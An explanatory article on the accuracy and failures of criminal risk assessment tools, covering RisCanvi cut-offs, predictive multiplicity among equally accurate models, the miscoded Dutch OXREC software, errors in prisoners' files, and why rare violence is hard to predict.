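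Comparing RisCanvi's screening form with the full version shows how much the cut-off matters. The screening form has only ten items and rates people as low or high risk. In Dribia's data it missed 40% of reoffenders and had a false positive rate of 31%, for a balanced accuracy of 64%. The full version had a balanced accuracy of 56% and a miss rate twice as high. Its AUC was slightly lower (0.65 against 0.68), but not by enough to explain the difference in miss rates. If these figures carry over to the people released in 2019, the prison service could have closed perhaps half of the gap between the full version and the new models by changing the cut-off. Dribia advised against leaving that choice to an algorithm, because it requires knowing how staff use the ratings.

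### Four years of reoffenders only

Singh and Castillo selected the new models' training data differently for earlier and later releases. For 2010 to 2014, they used all 8,177 releases, 44% of which ended in reoffending. For 2015 to 2018, they used only the 1,958 people who had already reoffended. They left out roughly 5,500 others because it was too early to know whether these people would go five years without reoffending. Selecting recent cases by their outcome is related to the selective labels problem.

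The addition raises the share of reoffenders in the training data to about 55%, almost twice the share in the test set. Singh and Castillo's integer scores give reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal total weight during training, which should offset the difference in numbers but can't correct for differences in release date. Everybody in the training data who left prison after 2014 reoffended, so anything that became more common in prison files after 2014 will look like a risk factor. If staff began to record drug problems more thoroughly in 2015, for instance, the model would overestimate the risk associated with a recorded drug problem, and therefore the risk of many people released in 2019.

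The results fit this explanation. Between training and testing, the integer score's false positive rate rose from 26% to 43%, and CatBoost's rose from 26% to 47%. Both models also missed fewer reoffenders in testing than in training, as expected if they were rating everybody higher. But a general change in the prison population could have had the same effect.

Singh and Castillo reply that any agency training a model today faces the same gap, because it always takes five years to confirm that someone has not reoffended. They also report that training only on the complete years lowered accuracy, but they give no figures. An agency has other options, such as predicting reoffending within two years, which would let it use more recent releases. At the least, it should check the false positive rate on a recent group with complete outcomes before setting a cut-off.

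### Why equally accurate scores disagree

Choosing the most accurate model does not always settle how to rate a particular person. The earlier formula starts at −2.0 and adds 0.8 for being under 25 and 0.3 for each prior arrest. A rival formula starts at the same value but adds 0.2 for being under 25 and 0.4 for each arrest. With a 40% cut-off, the first formula rates a 22-year-old with three arrests as high risk (43%) and puts a 30-year-old with four arrests below the cut-off (31%). The rival formula reverses these ratings, giving the 22-year-old 35% and the 30-year-old just over 40%.

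Now suppose the test data contain 100 people of each kind, and 40 in each group reoffend. Each formula wrongly flags 60 people in one group and misses 40 reoffenders in the other, so each makes 100 mistakes. We therefore can't choose between the formulas on accuracy, even though they disagree about all 200 people.

Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It is more common where prediction is poor, because two models can give a person opposite ratings only if one of them is wrong. If each is wrong about a third of the time, they can disagree about as many as two-thirds of people. A person whom one model rejects can then point to an equally good model that would have accepted them. Black, Raghavan and Barocas called this a "crisis of justifiability" in 2022, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the phrase.

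Singh and Castillo measured the problem using their 78 integer scores. They started the computer's search from ten different points. They kept models that were within one percentage point of the best error rate and had similar gaps in error rates between groups of prisoners. The weights varied widely from model to model, but two models picked at random gave the same rating to a random person in the test set 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people.

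The models in Catalonia agreed far more often than they might have. If each of the 78 models were wrong about a third of people, and the mistakes were spread as evenly as possible, 26 models would misjudge each person and two models picked at random would agree only 55% of the time. The Catalan models mostly misjudged the same people, and their disagreements involved prisoners close to the cut-off.

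The 91% average includes the 70% of prisoners on whom all the models agreed. On the other 560 or so, two models picked at random must have agreed only about 70% of the time, so the choice of model had a real influence on these prisoners' ratings.

### Why earlier studies found more disagreement

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) trained their own models on the Florida data that ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Their best model was wrong about 33% of people. For 44% of people, they could find a model that gave the opposite rating to the best model's and was at most one percentage point less accurate. A single such model could reverse the ratings of 17% of people. Across eight datasets on rearrest or failure to appear, the share of people whose rating could change ranged from 4% to 53%.

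They got these figures by searching, person by person, for the most accurate model that would reverse that person's rating. When they instead produced 1,100 models by varying the settings of logistic regression, the 44% fell to 10% and the 17% to 7%. Singh and Castillo's pool of 78 models is closer to this second set, so their 30% probably underestimates how many prisoners some equally good model would rate differently. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that their study does not answer that question. However, they had good reasons to exclude many rival models, such as ones in which rehabilitation increases a prisoner's risk, and with fewer models, ratings are less likely to differ.

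Cooper and colleagues tested how much ratings change when the training data includes slightly different people. They trained 101 random forests, each on a different random sample of the same Florida data. For about half of the people in the test set, two of these models agreed less than 70% of the time, and for nearly a quarter the models split almost evenly. Random forests trained on a small dataset are unusually unstable, so a short points table should vary less. Wang and colleagues trained their Kentucky integer scores on five overlapping portions of the data and usually got the same table at least four times. All 78 Catalan models learned from the same training set, so the 91% does not include disagreement caused by differences in training data.

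It also covers only yes-or-no ratings. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models that agree on every such rating can still give a person very different probabilities. This matters when a judge sees a percentage, or when a tool has three risk levels, as RisCanvi does.

### Giving each prisoner the lowest score

Singh and Castillo propose settling disagreements between models in the prisoner's favour, by rating a prisoner high risk only if all 78 models agree. They appeal to *favor rei*, the principle that doubt should benefit the accused, and argue that prisoners can hardly contest a score when they cannot see the alternatives. A wrong "high" score can also be used against a prisoner after staff correct it, since prosecutors have cited RisCanvi scores that staff had already overridden.

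In a test set of about 550 reoffenders and 1,330 others, the rule misses about 170 reoffenders, compared with 95 for the basic integer score, but wrongly flags about 370 people instead of 570. For each additional reoffender it misses, the rule spares two to three people a wrong "high". Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad each error is relative to the other, as does the choice of cut-off. Someone who thinks a missed reoffender is five times as bad as a wrong "high" should reject the trade.

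Although the lowest-score rule is meant to favour prisoners, it would be much harsher on them than RisCanvi, the current tool. Replacing RisCanvi with this rule would correctly flag about 290 more reoffenders and wrongly flag about 300 more people.

A simpler method could probably do most of what the rule does. The rule's balanced accuracy is 70.6%, against 70.0% for the basic integer score, so it mainly trades one kind of error for the other, as a higher cut-off would. It may also be correcting for models that overestimate everyone's risk because non-reoffenders are missing from the data. Singh and Castillo show that the rule beats averaging the models, picking one at random or taking the highest score. A more informative comparison would be with a single integer score whose cut-off is raised until it has the same false positive rate as the rule. If that score did equally well, the other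 77 models would be unnecessary.

Taking the lowest score also has practical drawbacks. Adding a 79th model to the 78 could lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so the severity of the rule depends on when the developers stop searching for models. Prisoners' scores will come from different tables, and if the table that gives a prisoner his lowest score ignores education, finishing a course may not improve that score. RisCanvi also helps staff to plan rehabilitation, which is meant to be more intensive for people at higher risk. A score that is too low can therefore keep a prisoner off a programme, so giving him the benefit of the doubt here would mean using a higher score.

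Cooper and colleagues prefer to give no rating when the models disagree too much. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) recommends the same in medicine, with a human reviewing the unstable cases. Requiring 75% agreement would have left almost half of the people in the Florida data without a rating from the random forests. That would inconvenience a busy court, but the lost ratings would have been the least reliable. Judges would still have to decide these cases, knowing that the score offers little help.

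## Software faults and wrong information about the person

A well-chosen formula still gives wrong scores if programmers copy it incorrectly or staff enter false information. A clerk's addition error on a form affects one defendant, but a programming mistake affects everyone whose case reaches the faulty code until somebody finds it, which took seven years in one instance in the Netherlands.

### Three faults in the Dutch OXREC

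Researchers at the University of Oxford developed the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OXREC) in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The three Dutch probation organisations adopted it in 2018. In 2023 and 2024 their officers used it more than 43,500 times a year, mostly to advise prosecutors and courts. An officer enters 13 facts about the person, including age, drug misuse, income and neighbourhood, and OXREC estimates the probability of any new offence and of a violent one. For any new offence, a probability below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium, and above 50% as high.

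In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) compared the service's program code with the published formula. Its report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (February 2026) describes three faults, all present since 2018.

The program's first fault was to swap OXREC's two formulas, one for people who have been detained and the other for people who have not. The second was to treat anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. By itself, the second fault would have given those people the wrong formula, but because of the swap they got the right one.

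| Group | Formula they should have had | Formula the program used | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detained | Not detained | Detained | Too high |
| Detained for less than six months | Detained | Detained | None |
| Detained for six months or more | Detained | Not detained | Too low |

The third fault was a wrong number. In the published formula for general reoffending, drug misuse has a weight of 0.571, but the program used 0.512. In this kind of model, a weight multiplies the rate at which people reoffend. If a person's risk would be 25% without a drug problem, the published weight raises it to

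1 − (1 − 0.25)^(e^0.571) = 40%,

while the program's weight raises it to 38%. (The example ignores a later adjustment that lowered all scores to fit Dutch reoffending rates.) An error of two points is small, but it affected everybody with a drug problem.

The Dutch version also lacked two items from the original. The service dropped migration background because using it would have discriminated directly by ethnicity. Nobody re-estimated the other weights. Instead, the program gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, since 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The other missing item was severe mental illness, such as psychosis, which the Dutch test data did not cover. The program scored everyone as having no such illness, and officers could not record one, so it underestimated the risk of people who had one.

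Together, the faults and omissions meant that no OXREC prediction since 2018 had matched what the full formula would have given, though some were so close that the difference disappeared in rounding.

### What the 21% measures

To estimate the damage, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It scored each one twice, once with the correct formula and once as the service's software would have.

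| Risk category from the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the software gave too low a probability in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. Where it gave too high a probability, the average error was 6.2 points, and some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points. The fault affected predictions of violent reoffending less because the formulas for detained people and for others differ less for violence.

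The widely quoted 21% is therefore a share of combinations, each counted once however rare it is, and the share of real people in the wrong category could be quite different. If the simulation covered every item in the original tool, half of its combinations describe women and half describe people with a severe mental illness, far higher shares than probation officers see. Since the software always underestimated the effect of severe mental illness, the simulation probably exaggerates how often real scores were too low.

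The benchmark is also debatable, because the "correct" scores apparently take account of each person's migration background, which the service had good legal reasons to leave out. If so, some of the 21% would reflect that decision rather than a programming mistake. The government's response, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), nevertheless attributes the whole figure to faults in the implementation.

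The simulation also compared the software with the intended formula, not with what people later did, so it can't measure how much the faults reduced accuracy.

### Why nobody noticed

Before OXREC's launch, its developers validated the formula on data about 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The faults were in the program that the service's officers used, which this study did not test. The service ran too few software tests to find these faults and did not validate the tool again after 2018. No single person or committee was responsible for maintaining it.

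The officers were badly placed to notice a wrong score. Their screens did not show the weights, so an officer surprised by a score could not see which answers had produced it. Officers also heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, and that they should not simply push OXREC aside. The comparison with a coin toss seems unfair, because the officers were working from a structured questionnaire on nine areas of a person's life, and in reviews of the research structured judgement is about as accurate as actuarial tools. The advice was also risky, because an officer who believed it would take a strange score as a sign of their own mistake.

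In interviews, five officers told the Inspectorate that they gave OXREC as much weight as their own estimate and that it sometimes settled doubtful cases, although some felt free to depart from it. In 2023 and 2024, the officers' final ratings matched OXREC's in 78% of cases. The score appeared on the screen just before the officers had to give their own rating, and nobody can say how many ratings would have matched if they had never seen it.

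### Neighbourhood, income and privacy

Two of the items had been controversial for years. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The service replied that its version did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister argued that the item measured socio-economic status, but neither explained why neighbourhood could not be a proxy for ethnicity.

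The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use such items only under strict conditions, such as showing that they improve the tool substantially and that no reasonable alternative exists. The Inspectorate concluded that the service had not met the conditions and that its use of the two items was therefore prohibited. The service had claimed that the neighbourhood score changes a probability by only 0 to 2% on average. If that is right, the item probably does little harm, but there is little reason to keep it. Nobody had measured the effect of removing income.

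The service had also failed to carry out the data-protection impact assessments that European privacy law requires for tools that profile people. An existing assessment of the advisory process as a whole did not mention the algorithms. In a proper assessment, somebody might have had to justify the neighbourhood item. It would probably not have uncovered the swapped formulas, which only a test of the program could reveal.

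### The pause, and what remains unknown

The Inspectorate warned the service's directors in July 2025, and the service corrected the swap that autumn. It kept using OXREC until 12 February 2026, the day the government sent the report to parliament, so for seven months courts continued to receive scores from a tool that the service knew to be faulty. In a written exchange, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), State Secretary Van Bruggen defended the delay by saying that so many officers needed new working arrangements first.

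If the service repaired the swapped formulas without also repairing the six-month rule, it introduced a new error. With the formulas in their proper places, the six-month rule no longer cancels out, and people detained for less than six months receive scores that are too low. The ministry mentions "some" adjustments and specifically the repair of the swap, but does not say whether the service repaired the six-month rule at the same time.

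During the pause, officers assess risk with the structured questionnaire, and a colleague checks the result. The service intends to bring OXREC back after a full check of the software and a review of the two disputed items. It also has to settle whether OXREC is legally an AI system, which it had denied. On 4 March 2026 Van Bruggen promised parliament a progress report in the autumn. No restart seems to have been publicly announced since.

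The Inspectorate did not examine how much OXREC influenced the service's advice, or how prosecutors and courts weighed that advice. It found 97 published judgments that mention an OXREC estimate, all of them for general reoffending, where the faults did more damage. The true number is presumably higher, because Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, but a mention does not prove that the score affected the sentence.

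According to the ministry, nobody can now establish whether officers would have given different advice, because their judgement cannot be reconstructed. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), Van Bruggen answered no when asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly heavy sentence because of an algorithm. This is weak reassurance, because the ministry thinks such effects cannot be traced.

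A more limited inquiry looks possible. The service has collected data with OXREC since 2018 and could run people's original answers through the corrected program. This would identify most of the people whose reports contained the wrong category, and their lawyers could then check whether the court had relied on it. It would not show what an officer would have written with the correct category.

### Errors in a person's file

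Even a correct program depends on the facts that staff enter. The invented formula from the previous section gives a 22-year-old with two prior arrests a risk of 35%. If the police database lists one of those arrests twice, the formula puts his risk at 43%, above the 40% cut-off. The same mistake moves a 30-year-old from 20% to 25%, which leaves him in the same category.

A validation study can miss mistakes in people's records, just as it can miss biased policing, because the test data contain them too. If 100 of 1,000 men recorded with three prior arrests really have two, a tool can be well calibrated for the 1,000 as a whole and still overestimate the risk of those 100. To find the errors, somebody has to compare the entries with the original documents or ask the men.

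*When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York. A parole board refused to release him despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after he received a high score from the commercial tool COMPAS. He found that an assessor had answered one of the questions about him wrongly. But the company behind COMPAS treated the weights of the questions as a trade secret, so he could not show the board how much the wrong answer had raised his score.

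OXREC's formula, by contrast, was public, and probation reports stated the resulting percentage. A lawyer who also had the client's answers could have recalculated the score and found that it was wrong, but apparently nobody did. To check a score, a person needs the answers, the weights and a reason to suspect an error.

Prisoners in England and Wales have made similar complaints about the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which prison and probation staff use to assess risk and plan sentences. They say that assessments contain untrue or outdated statements, that later assessors repeat them, and that getting them corrected is slow and difficult. These complaints cannot show how common such errors are, because people with accurate files have no reason to complain. But errors could plausibly persist wherever staff start from the previous assessment, because a mistake repeated in four successive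 reports can look better supported than one that appears once.

NPR reported in *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release* (2022) that about 14,000 people had ended up in the wrong risk category under PATTERN, the tool that American federal prisons introduced under the First Step Act. Prisoners generally need a "minimum" or "low" rating to use the credits they earn in programmes towards earlier release. An error of one category can therefore keep somebody in prison longer, even if no judge or parole board looks at the score.

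### When two assessors give different answers

Some answers are wrong because the file is wrong, but some questions have no obviously right answer. Two officers may read the same file and disagree about whether a man who smokes cannabis every weekend has a drug problem. In the OXREC example above, that one answer raises his estimated risk from 25% to 40% and moves him from the low to the medium category. This is a far larger effect than that of the faulty drug weight, which changed the result by two points.

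Simple percentages make agreement look better than it is. Suppose that two officers each assess the same 100 people for drug problems:

| | Second officer: yes | Second officer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer: yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First officer: no | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree about 85 people. But if the officers had handed out the same number of "yes" answers at random, they would still have agreed about 71, because most answers are "no". Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the assessors achieve:

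κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These officers' kappa of 0.48 means they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They agreed on only ten of the 25 people whom at least one officer thought had a drug problem.

Clear definitions help only if they are the ones the developers used to set the weights. The Swedish data behind OXREC counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also counted volunteers and people who looked after their children. Two Dutch officers could therefore agree that a volunteer was employed and still give an answer that did not fit the formula. The Inspectorate found that definitions differed for 11 of the 13 items, and OXREC's developers acknowledged that this might have contributed to its weaker performance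 in the Netherlands.

### Checking the program and the answers

The easiest precaution is to work out a few cases by hand from the published formula and compare the results with the program's. For OXREC, checking an invented person with no detention would have exposed the swapped formulas, and adding a drug problem would have exposed the wrong weight. Whoever does the calculation should not work from the program's code, because they may copy its mistakes.

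This test would not have revealed the six-month rule, because the swap hid it. The rule would have shown up only when somebody reran the same cases after repairing the swap. An agency should therefore keep its test cases and rerun them after every update, including bug fixes. Test cases should also include people just below and just above each boundary, such as five and seven months of detention, since programmers often make mistakes there.

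Wrong answers require a different check. A second assessor can score a random sample of files without seeing the first assessor's answers, and compare factual items with court and police documents. The sample need not be large. If the second assessor finds errors in 10% of 200 files, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 14%, a range precise enough to decide whether staff need better definitions or more training. Those 200 files are less than 0.5% of the Dutch service's annual assessments.

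The person assessed should also see the answers before anybody uses the score. They will probably know whether they had a job or whether a charge belongs to somebody else with the same name. The agency needs to correct factual mistakes, recalculate the score and send the new one to everybody who received the old one. Disputes about judgement, such as whether a man's drinking is a problem, are harder to settle, but the report can at least record that he disagrees.

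But people have little reason to report mistakes in their favour. An agency that relied only on their corrections would remove the errors that make scores too high and keep most of those that make them too low. The random sample finds errors in both directions, so the agency needs it even where every prisoner can see and challenge their own file.

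## How accurate the scores are, and why predicting rare violence is hardest

Even a score calculated with the right formula from the right answers can predict a person's behavior poorly. Most validation studies measure accuracy only by the AUC, and a judge can't work out from the AUC alone how often a tool's "high risk" rating is right.

### AUC, calibration and the likelihood ratio

The AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender in which the reoffender has the higher score. Suppose two people who reoffended had scores of 7 and 4, and three who did not had scores of 5, 3 and 2. The reoffender has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

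The tool in the 1,000-person error table has only two ratings, so a reoffender and a non-reoffender often get the same one. The reoffender is rated higher in 60% × 70% = 42% of pairs, and another 46% are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.65, which is typical of real tools.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every predicted probability, the AUC would stay the same, but a person with a real risk of 40% would be reported as having a 20% risk. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, would reveal the mistake. A simple way to do this is to divide the expected number of reoffenders by the observed number. If a tool gives 200 people a risk of 30% each, it predicts 60 reoffenders. If only 40 reoffend, the ratio is 1.5.

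Good calibration is not enough either. A tool that gave all 1,000 people a risk of 30% could be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, because its scores would not separate higher-risk people from lower-risk people.

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a tool flags reoffenders divided by the rate at which it flags everybody else. In the example it is 60% / 30% = 2. Multiplying the odds of reoffending by this ratio gives the odds for a flagged person. A base rate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Doubling them gives 6 to 7, or 46%, which is the positive predictive value in the error table.

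A tool can have a high likelihood ratio and still find very few reoffenders. Suppose another tool flags only three of the 1,000 people, and two of those three reoffend. Its likelihood ratio is 4.7, more than twice that of the first tool, but it misses 298 of the 300 reoffenders.

### What the reviews found

In *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools. The studies had all appeared by the end of 2018, some outside academic journals. The reviewers judged the tools' validity "good to excellent". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs behind this judgment ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

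The usual labels for AUC can make risk tools sound more accurate than they are. According to R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, analysts commonly call an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 "good" and anything from 0.71 "excellent". An "excellent" tool can therefore rank the wrong person as higher risk in 29% of pairs.

Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, avoided such labels because researchers define them differently. They looked for validation studies of 11 common tools and found 36, covering 597,665 people in seven countries. Their main analysis used only the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors. The AUCs in these studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

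| Tool | Large independent studies | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PCRA, for people under federal supervision in the United States | 2 | 0.73 |
| Static-99, for sexual offences | 4 | 0.66 |
| Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) | 6 | 0.64 |
| PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist | 2 | 0.62 |

COMPAS and one other tool each had a single large independent study. Only the developers had validated OASys, the tool used in England and Wales, and two other tools had no eligible study.

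Smaller studies and studies by the tools' own developers tended to report higher AUCs. Fazel and colleagues cite guidance that a validation study needs at least 100 people who reoffend, which means about 500 participants if 20% do. For an event that happens to 3% of people, the same rule requires more than 3,300 participants.

Fazel and colleagues also cite OXREC, the tool that the Dutch probation service programmed wrongly, as an example of a better one. They give its AUC as 0.76, but Fazel helped develop OXREC and the figure comes from the developers' own study, so the warning about developers applies here too.

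Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99. In the larger one, which covered 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as the records showed. At that ratio, in a group of men given a 19% risk, 10% were rearrested for a sexual offence. Offences that never led to an arrest may explain some of the difference. The other study had a ratio of 1.3, but with 475 men it was too small to rule out perfect calibration.

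Fourteen of the 16 large independent studies had a high risk of bias. In ten of them, researchers could not see offences people committed after moving to another state or region. Fazel and colleagues concede that their checklist, PROBAST, comes from medicine and may be too strict for studies of crime.

### Machine learning for violence

Studies of machine learning often report much higher AUCs. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of 40 "black box" models, which are too complex for a person to follow from input to result. The AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but the reviewers rated 31 of the studies (81.6%) at high risk of bias and recommended none of the models for use.

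A serious fault in one area, such as the choice of participants or the analysis, was enough for a "high" rating, so the 81.6% does not mean four in five models are worthless. But most of the problems were in the analysis, and several of them make a model look more accurate than it is.

The most common fault was having too few violent people for the number of items. Kozhevnikova and colleagues looked for at least 20 violent cases per item. Six of the 40 models met this standard, and 20 had fewer than ten cases per item. An Austrian study had 46 reoffenders and 37 items, or 1.2 reoffenders per item. With so many items, some will separate the reoffenders from the rest by chance. Even if all 37 were irrelevant, about two would pass the usual 5% significance test. A flexible model can also combine items, which creates many more chance patterns it can fit. Fitting these patterns is called overfitting,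 and it makes the model less accurate on new people than on its training data.

Some researchers made the problem worse by testing each item separately and keeping those that seemed to matter. In six studies, the predictors may have overlapped with the outcome, for example if a clerk counted a man's violent convictions after the follow-up period and included the new one. Eight studies may have included too many violent people, which tends to raise the predicted probabilities.

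Testing a model on people from another place or period would reveal many of these faults, but only three studies did so. One was the comparison by Wang and colleagues described earlier, which the reviewers singled out for taking every precaution against bias. Even so, the AUC for violence within six months fell from 0.85 to 0.69 on data from a different place. The Brazilian study that reported an AUC of 0.99 did no such test and did not state how many violent people it included.

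The review left out simpler models such as logistic regression, so it can't show that complex ones are worse. Kozhevnikova and colleagues do recommend simple methods for ordinary court and prison records.

### People against tools

A score with an AUC of 0.65 may still be an improvement if the judge would do worse alone. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) cast doubt on that improvement by comparing COMPAS with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Florida. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 1,000 defendants and 20,000 predictions in total.

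The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only two facts, age and number of past convictions, was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which used 137.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that the experiment's design had helped the participants. The descriptions contained little irrelevant information, and participants learned after each prediction whether it was right. Judges rarely find out what happened to a defendant, and almost never immediately. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 645 people and withheld this feedback from some of them. They also added three sets of cases, including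 one in which participants predicted violent rearrest. The table shows the share of correct predictions for the Florida defendants.

| | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody is rearrested | 52% | 89% |

Lin and colleagues confirmed the original result for any rearrest. For violent rearrest, COMPAS was much more accurate than the participants who got no feedback, but no more accurate than a rule that predicts no one will be violent. It beat the participants because they overestimated how common violence is, even though the experimenters had repeatedly told them the base rate.

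Ranking is a fairer test, because a rule that makes the same prediction for everyone cannot rank anyone. Lin and colleagues used files from a southwestern state in which 9% of people returned to prison, and gave participants 15 facts about each person, including work and drug use. The half that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with about 50% for a random half. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R contained 74%, and the riskiest half according to a logistic regression on the same facts contained 80%. Participants given only the five basic facts did about as well as the tools, and those given all 15 seem to have made little use of the other ten.

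The participants were online volunteers, not judges, so a tool that outperforms them may not outperform a court. The extra facts were all relevant and consistent, whereas a real case file contains irrelevant and contradictory material that could mislead a reader further. But a judge also sees things that no tool records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis of a field trial of the Public Safety Assessment in a court, which found that the tool's recommendations on cash bail led to more errors about reoffending, particularly more false positives, than judges' own decisions.

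The older evidence that tools predict better than unaided judgment is weaker than its reputation suggests. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, examined nine earlier reviews and the 46 studies of unaided judgment that those reviews used. Two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or before, and 89% had a high risk of bias. Many studies treated an official decision, such as release, as a prediction, without asking anyone to make one. The 2025 meta-analysis described earlier, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, fills much of this gap with direct comparisons.

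Language models have not done well at this task so far. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite a study by Mallari and colleagues in which language models generally did worse than both conventional models and people. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a test on defendants assigned to different judges, in which the language model's predictions added nothing to the ordinary case data. But the ordinary data hardly predicted recidivism either, so there may have been little for any method to find.

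Language models are improving quickly, so newer ones may do better. But a large gain seems unlikely if they receive only the usual facts, because very different statistical methods already reach about the same AUC using those facts.

### The same tool at a base rate of 3%

In the 1,000-person example, 30% of people reoffended. Suppose instead that the tool has to predict violence, which 3% of people commit, and that its error rates stay the same, so it still flags 60% of those who commit violence and 30% of those who don't.

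| | Rated high risk | Not rated high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Not violent | 291 | 679 | 970 |
| Total | 309 | 691 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 309 people, and 18 of them are violent. The positive predictive value has fallen from 46% to under 6% because non-violent people now outnumber violent ones by 32 to 1 among everyone assessed. The AUC is still 0.65, and the likelihood ratio is still 2.

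The flag is still informative, since flagged people are more than three times as likely to be violent as the others (5.8% against 1.7%). A judge needs both rates, because the ratio alone would sound alarming and the 5.8% alone would make the tool seem pointless. The "not high risk" rating is right for 98% of the people who receive it, but it would be right for 97% if everybody received it. Palo Alto University's figure of 91% for the low-risk ratings of violence tools needs the same comparison before it can be taken as evidence that the tools are accurate.

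A base rate of 3% is realistic for violence before trial. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that police rearrest "typically less than 1% to 3%" of released defendants for a violent crime.

How good would a tool have to be for half of its flags to be right? The odds of violence are 3 to 97, and even odds are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio would have to be 97 / 3, or about 32. In general, if the base rate is π and the desired positive predictive value is α, the tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least

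α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this formula to pretrial tools and argues that none comes close. Its main evidence is the COMPAS data from Florida. Among 4,743 defendants, 39.6% of those who were violent and 9.2% of those who were not had been rated "high risk" for violence, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The next table shows what a tool with that ratio would achieve at different base rates.

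| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% correct flags | Correct flags with a ratio of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% (COMPAS data) | 4.8 | 47% |
| 5% | 19 | 18% |
| 3% | 32 | 12% |
| 1% | 99 | 4% |

If the rate of violence is 3%, a court that detained everyone flagged by such a tool would detain between eight and nine people for each one who would have been violent. Pollanen points out that rescaling the probabilities would not help, because it leaves people ranked in the same order. A tool's 12% risk estimate can be correct even if the tool cannot identify a group whose risk is 50%.

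### Does the limit hold?

The formula is simple algebra and applies to any yes-or-no flag. Pollanen's claim about real tools depends on further assumptions, including where the cut-off is set. A tool can reach a higher likelihood ratio by flagging only people with extreme scores, but it then misses more of the people who are violent. If the scores of violent and non-violent people follow two bell curves of equal width, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 reaches a ratio of 32 only at a cut-off that catches about one violent person in 50,000. With an AUC of 0.80 it would catch 2% of them, and with 0.90 it would catch 29%. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, but the AUCs of the tools in the reviews are well below 0.90.

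Pollanen takes the base rate from released defendants, but detained ones may be more dangerous. If they are, leaving them out makes the analysis less cautious, not more cautious as the paper assumes, because a higher base rate would lower the likelihood ratio that a tool needs. The effect is probably too small to make the tools accurate enough. With a ratio of 4.3, half of the flags are right only once the base rate reaches 19%. If judges release 72% of defendants, as in the New York data, and 3% of those are violent, then about 60% of the detained defendants would have to be violent to bring the overall rate to 19%, and judges who could identify such a group would have little need for a tool.

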